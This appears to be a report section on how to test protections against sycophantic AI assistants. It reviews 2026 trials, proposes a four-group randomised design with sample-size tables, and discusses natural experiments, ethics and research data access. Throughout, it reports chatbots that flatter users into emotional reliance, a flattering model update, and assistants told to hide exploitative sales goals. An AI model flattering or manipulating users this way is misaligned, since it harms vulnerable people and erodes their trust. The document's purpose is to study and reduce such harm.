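Outside researchers have begun to run such trials. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. By the end, users of the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but spent about as much time with other people.

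That is a small difference in how people felt, and the study doesn't show that anyone lost a friend. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic model made them no more likely to blame the other person in a conflict than one with a neutral model did. Unlike commercial assistants with memory, the trial's chatbots didn't retain earlier conversations, so the trial may understate how attached people become.

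A second trial shows how to track what people do outside one product. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, had 625 ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day, with a browser extension blocking more than thirty of them. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. Two weeks after the trial the gap was 0.16, but only 66% of the one-day group answered that survey, compared with 76% of the two-week group, which may have distorted the result. The trial tested having no assistant, so it can't show whether a less flattering one would help.

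Neither trial lasted long enough to settle the dispute, and longer studies lose many participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached only 439 of them, or 37%, about a year later. People whose lives had got worse may have been the least likely to reply. An earlier randomised study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), found no significant effect of the kind of voice or conversation it assigned, though heavier users did worse.

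### A trial with four groups

The decisive experiment would take place inside a popular assistant and, like the phishing trial at UC San Diego Health, include a control group. The developer would assign adult users by chance to one of four versions:

- the current product;
- the current product with a short warning before conversations about personal or political matters;
- a model with a protective default, which flatters less and asks about the other side of a quarrel before giving a verdict;
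- the protective default and the warning together.

Users could switch the default off, as in normal use, and the developer would record when they did so and for how long. Researchers would survey people after one, three and six months, without knowing which version each person had, and ask which other assistants they used. A smaller group could install a browser extension that records when people switch to other products, though it would miss phone use.

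Researchers would have to count each person in the group they started in, even if that person opted out or left. Dropping the people who opted out might remove the users most drawn to flattery and make the default look better than it is. Many people could opt out. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Counting everyone this way also means the difference between groups already reflects uptake and displacement, so researchers would not need to estimate them separately, as the earlier formula for harm prevented required.

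Researchers can't measure the main outcome from the assistant's transcripts. The default changes the replies, so a classifier that scores replies would score the default higher even if users were no better off. A lonely user who moves to a companion app would also disappear from the developer's logs, and the developer could mistake that for a recovery.

Supporters of user education might object that a warning is a weak version of their proposal, so a fifth group could take a course first. Komissarov suspects that people need more practice to resist AI flattery than they get from the short videos that work against misinformation. If he is right, the course should also help people who later switch to another assistant.

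### How many people it would take

Suppose the main outcome affects 0.15% of users, the share that OpenAI estimated show signs of emotional reliance in a given week, and a protection halves it. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ is the share harmed without the protection (0.0015) and *p*₂ the share harmed with it (0.00075). The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The answer is about 31,000 people per group. Even then, researchers would expect only about 47 cases in the unprotected group and 23 or 24 in the protected one.

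Other assumptions change the answer a lot.

| What the trial has to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| A halving of an outcome that affects 5% of users | 900 |
| A halving of an outcome that affects 0.15% | 31,000 |
| The same, if a fifth of users opt out and get no benefit | 52,000 |
| The same, if nobody opts out but half of the recorded cases are false alarms | 146,000 |
| A default that halves the harm beating a warning that cuts it by a quarter | 105,000 |
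| A warning that removes a quarter of the harm left by that default | 293,000 |

The last two rows matter most for this dispute. Showing that a default works is much easier than showing that it works better than a warning, or that the two work better together. Researchers would need fewer participants if they followed people for longer, since more than 0.15% would probably show signs of reliance at some point in six months. But signs that appear briefly in one week may not indicate lasting harm.

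A trial with four groups of 31,000 would need about 125,000 people, or roughly one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users. Even the largest trial in the table would need only about one in 1,000. An outside team would struggle to run even the smaller trial. Paying 125,000 people the $40 a week that Zhao and colleagues offered would cost about $130 million over six months. People would probably accept much less to keep using an assistant than to give one up, but the team would still have to recruit them and persuade them to stay.

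Outsiders can study more common outcomes. A simple comparison needs about 1,600 people per group to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in loneliness. Such a trial could test whether a default or a warning helps ordinary users more, but it can't show whether a protection prevents rare disasters.

### Natural experiments

When a company launches a protection in some countries before others, researchers can also compare how outcomes change in each group. If reported dependence falls from 10 to 7 users in 1,000 where the protection is on, and from 10 to 9 where it isn't, the best estimate is that the protection prevented two cases per 1,000 users. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Instagram's teen content setting, which Meta introduced in four countries before expanding it, offered a chance to make this kind of comparison.

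Laws that start on different dates allow a similar comparison. New York's rules on companion chatbots took effect about two months before California's, which leaves little time to compare those two states. Comparing them with states that have no such laws would allow more time, unless companies adopted the required reminders nationwide. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors would let researchers compare users just under 18 with users just over 18, though some younger users may have lied about their age.

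Sudden model changes affect all users at once, which makes them appealing as evidence but leaves no comparison group. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a risk of distorting users' beliefs, values or actions became more common in Claude feedback from late 2024 to late 2025, with a sharp rise around the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. They don't attribute the increase to the new models, because it was gradual and the people leaving feedback may have changed. The flattering GPT-4o update lasted only days, so studying it could reveal impulsive messages but not dependence that grows over months.

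### The ethics of a control group

A trial may be ethical even if it leaves some people without a protection that probably works, because the control group would get the product that everyone already has, with every existing safeguard for emergencies. The developer shouldn't make a model more manipulative for the sake of the comparison. If it plans to launch the protection anyway, it could give users access in random order, with the control group getting it six months later. An independent board could stop the trial early if one group were clearly doing worse.

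Protective defaults can also do harm, which is another reason to test them. Morrin and colleagues note that chatbots often cut off a conversation when a user mentions suicide, but evidence from therapy and crisis lines suggests that ending abruptly can leave people worse off. They propose supervised experiments that compare levels of sycophancy and ways of ending a conversation.

Consent is harder, because telling participants that the study concerns manipulation warns all of them, including the control group. Researchers could ask people to join a study of "different versions of the assistant" and explain the details afterwards. They would need separate, explicit consent to link anyone's conversations to health records. Companies already compare versions on real users to see which one people like, as OpenAI did before the April 2025 update. Those comparisons would be more useful to the people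 in them if companies also measured harm.

### Who can get the data

The developer holds most of what researchers need, and it has a financial interest in the result. It should therefore register in advance the outcome it will measure and the analysis it will run, and let an independent team work with the data in a secure environment. Anthropic has published the prompts and categories from its own analysis, so OpenAI or Google could apply them to their own users' conversations without exposing the messages.

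EU law may now force OpenAI to give some access to data. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's search function must now meet duties on risk assessment, independent audits and data access. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* that OpenAI had until the end of November to comply.

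The Act lets vetted researchers request data to study systemic risks, which include serious harm to mental wellbeing. But *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) says the designation covers only ChatGPT's retrieval of information, not its conversation, so a request for data on a conversation about a family quarrel may be refused. The access rules also don't oblige OpenAI to run a trial, although researchers could ask for the results of comparisons it has already made.

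No federal law in the US seems to give researchers a similar right. California's upcoming reports on companion chatbots will include the number of crisis referrals but not their results. Without better access, researchers depend on volunteers who donate their conversations, as the 18 people in *DelusionEval* did. Donated transcripts can show how harm develops, but not how common it is.

Outside auditors can catch some manipulation without a company's help. Jiang and colleagues trained programs that recognised exploitative sales pitches with 79% accuracy from the reply alone. The programs did worse when the pitches exploited weaknesses that weren't in the training data. When the operator had told the assistant to hide its goal, the programs also couldn't reliably detect whether the operator was responsible. Half the replies in the test sets were exploitative. Exploitation is probably rarer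 on a real website, so a larger share of the alarms there would be false.

### Results that would favour each side

Before anyone sees the data, both sides should agree on what results would change their minds. The table applies only if the trial is large enough for each comparison and researchers count each participant in the group they were originally assigned to.

| Result after six months | What it would favour |
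|---|---|
| The warning prevents more harm than the default, and its effect doesn't fade | User-side measures |
| The default prevents more harm than the warning, even after opt-outs and moves to other products | Developer-side measures |
| People with both protections suffer less harm than people with either one alone | A combination |
| The warning works better for political questions and the default for personal advice | A combination that uses each where it works |
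| The default reduces harm in the product, but users suffer as much harm elsewhere | Skills that users can take with them, or rules for the whole industry |
| Neither protection reduces harm | Neither, until someone designs a better one |

If the default and the warning prevent about the same amount of harm, the choice should depend on how much time or warmth users lose with each. The trial could measure the lost warmth by asking users how much they would pay, or how long they would wait, to get the old version back.

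Either measure could also reduce average harm while failing the people most at risk. If the default halved harm overall but most lonely users switched it off, that would support making it harder to switch off, for example with a waiting period, which the developer could test in the same way. If the warning helped confident users but not people in distress, it would be a poor substitute for changing the model, however much it reduced average harm.
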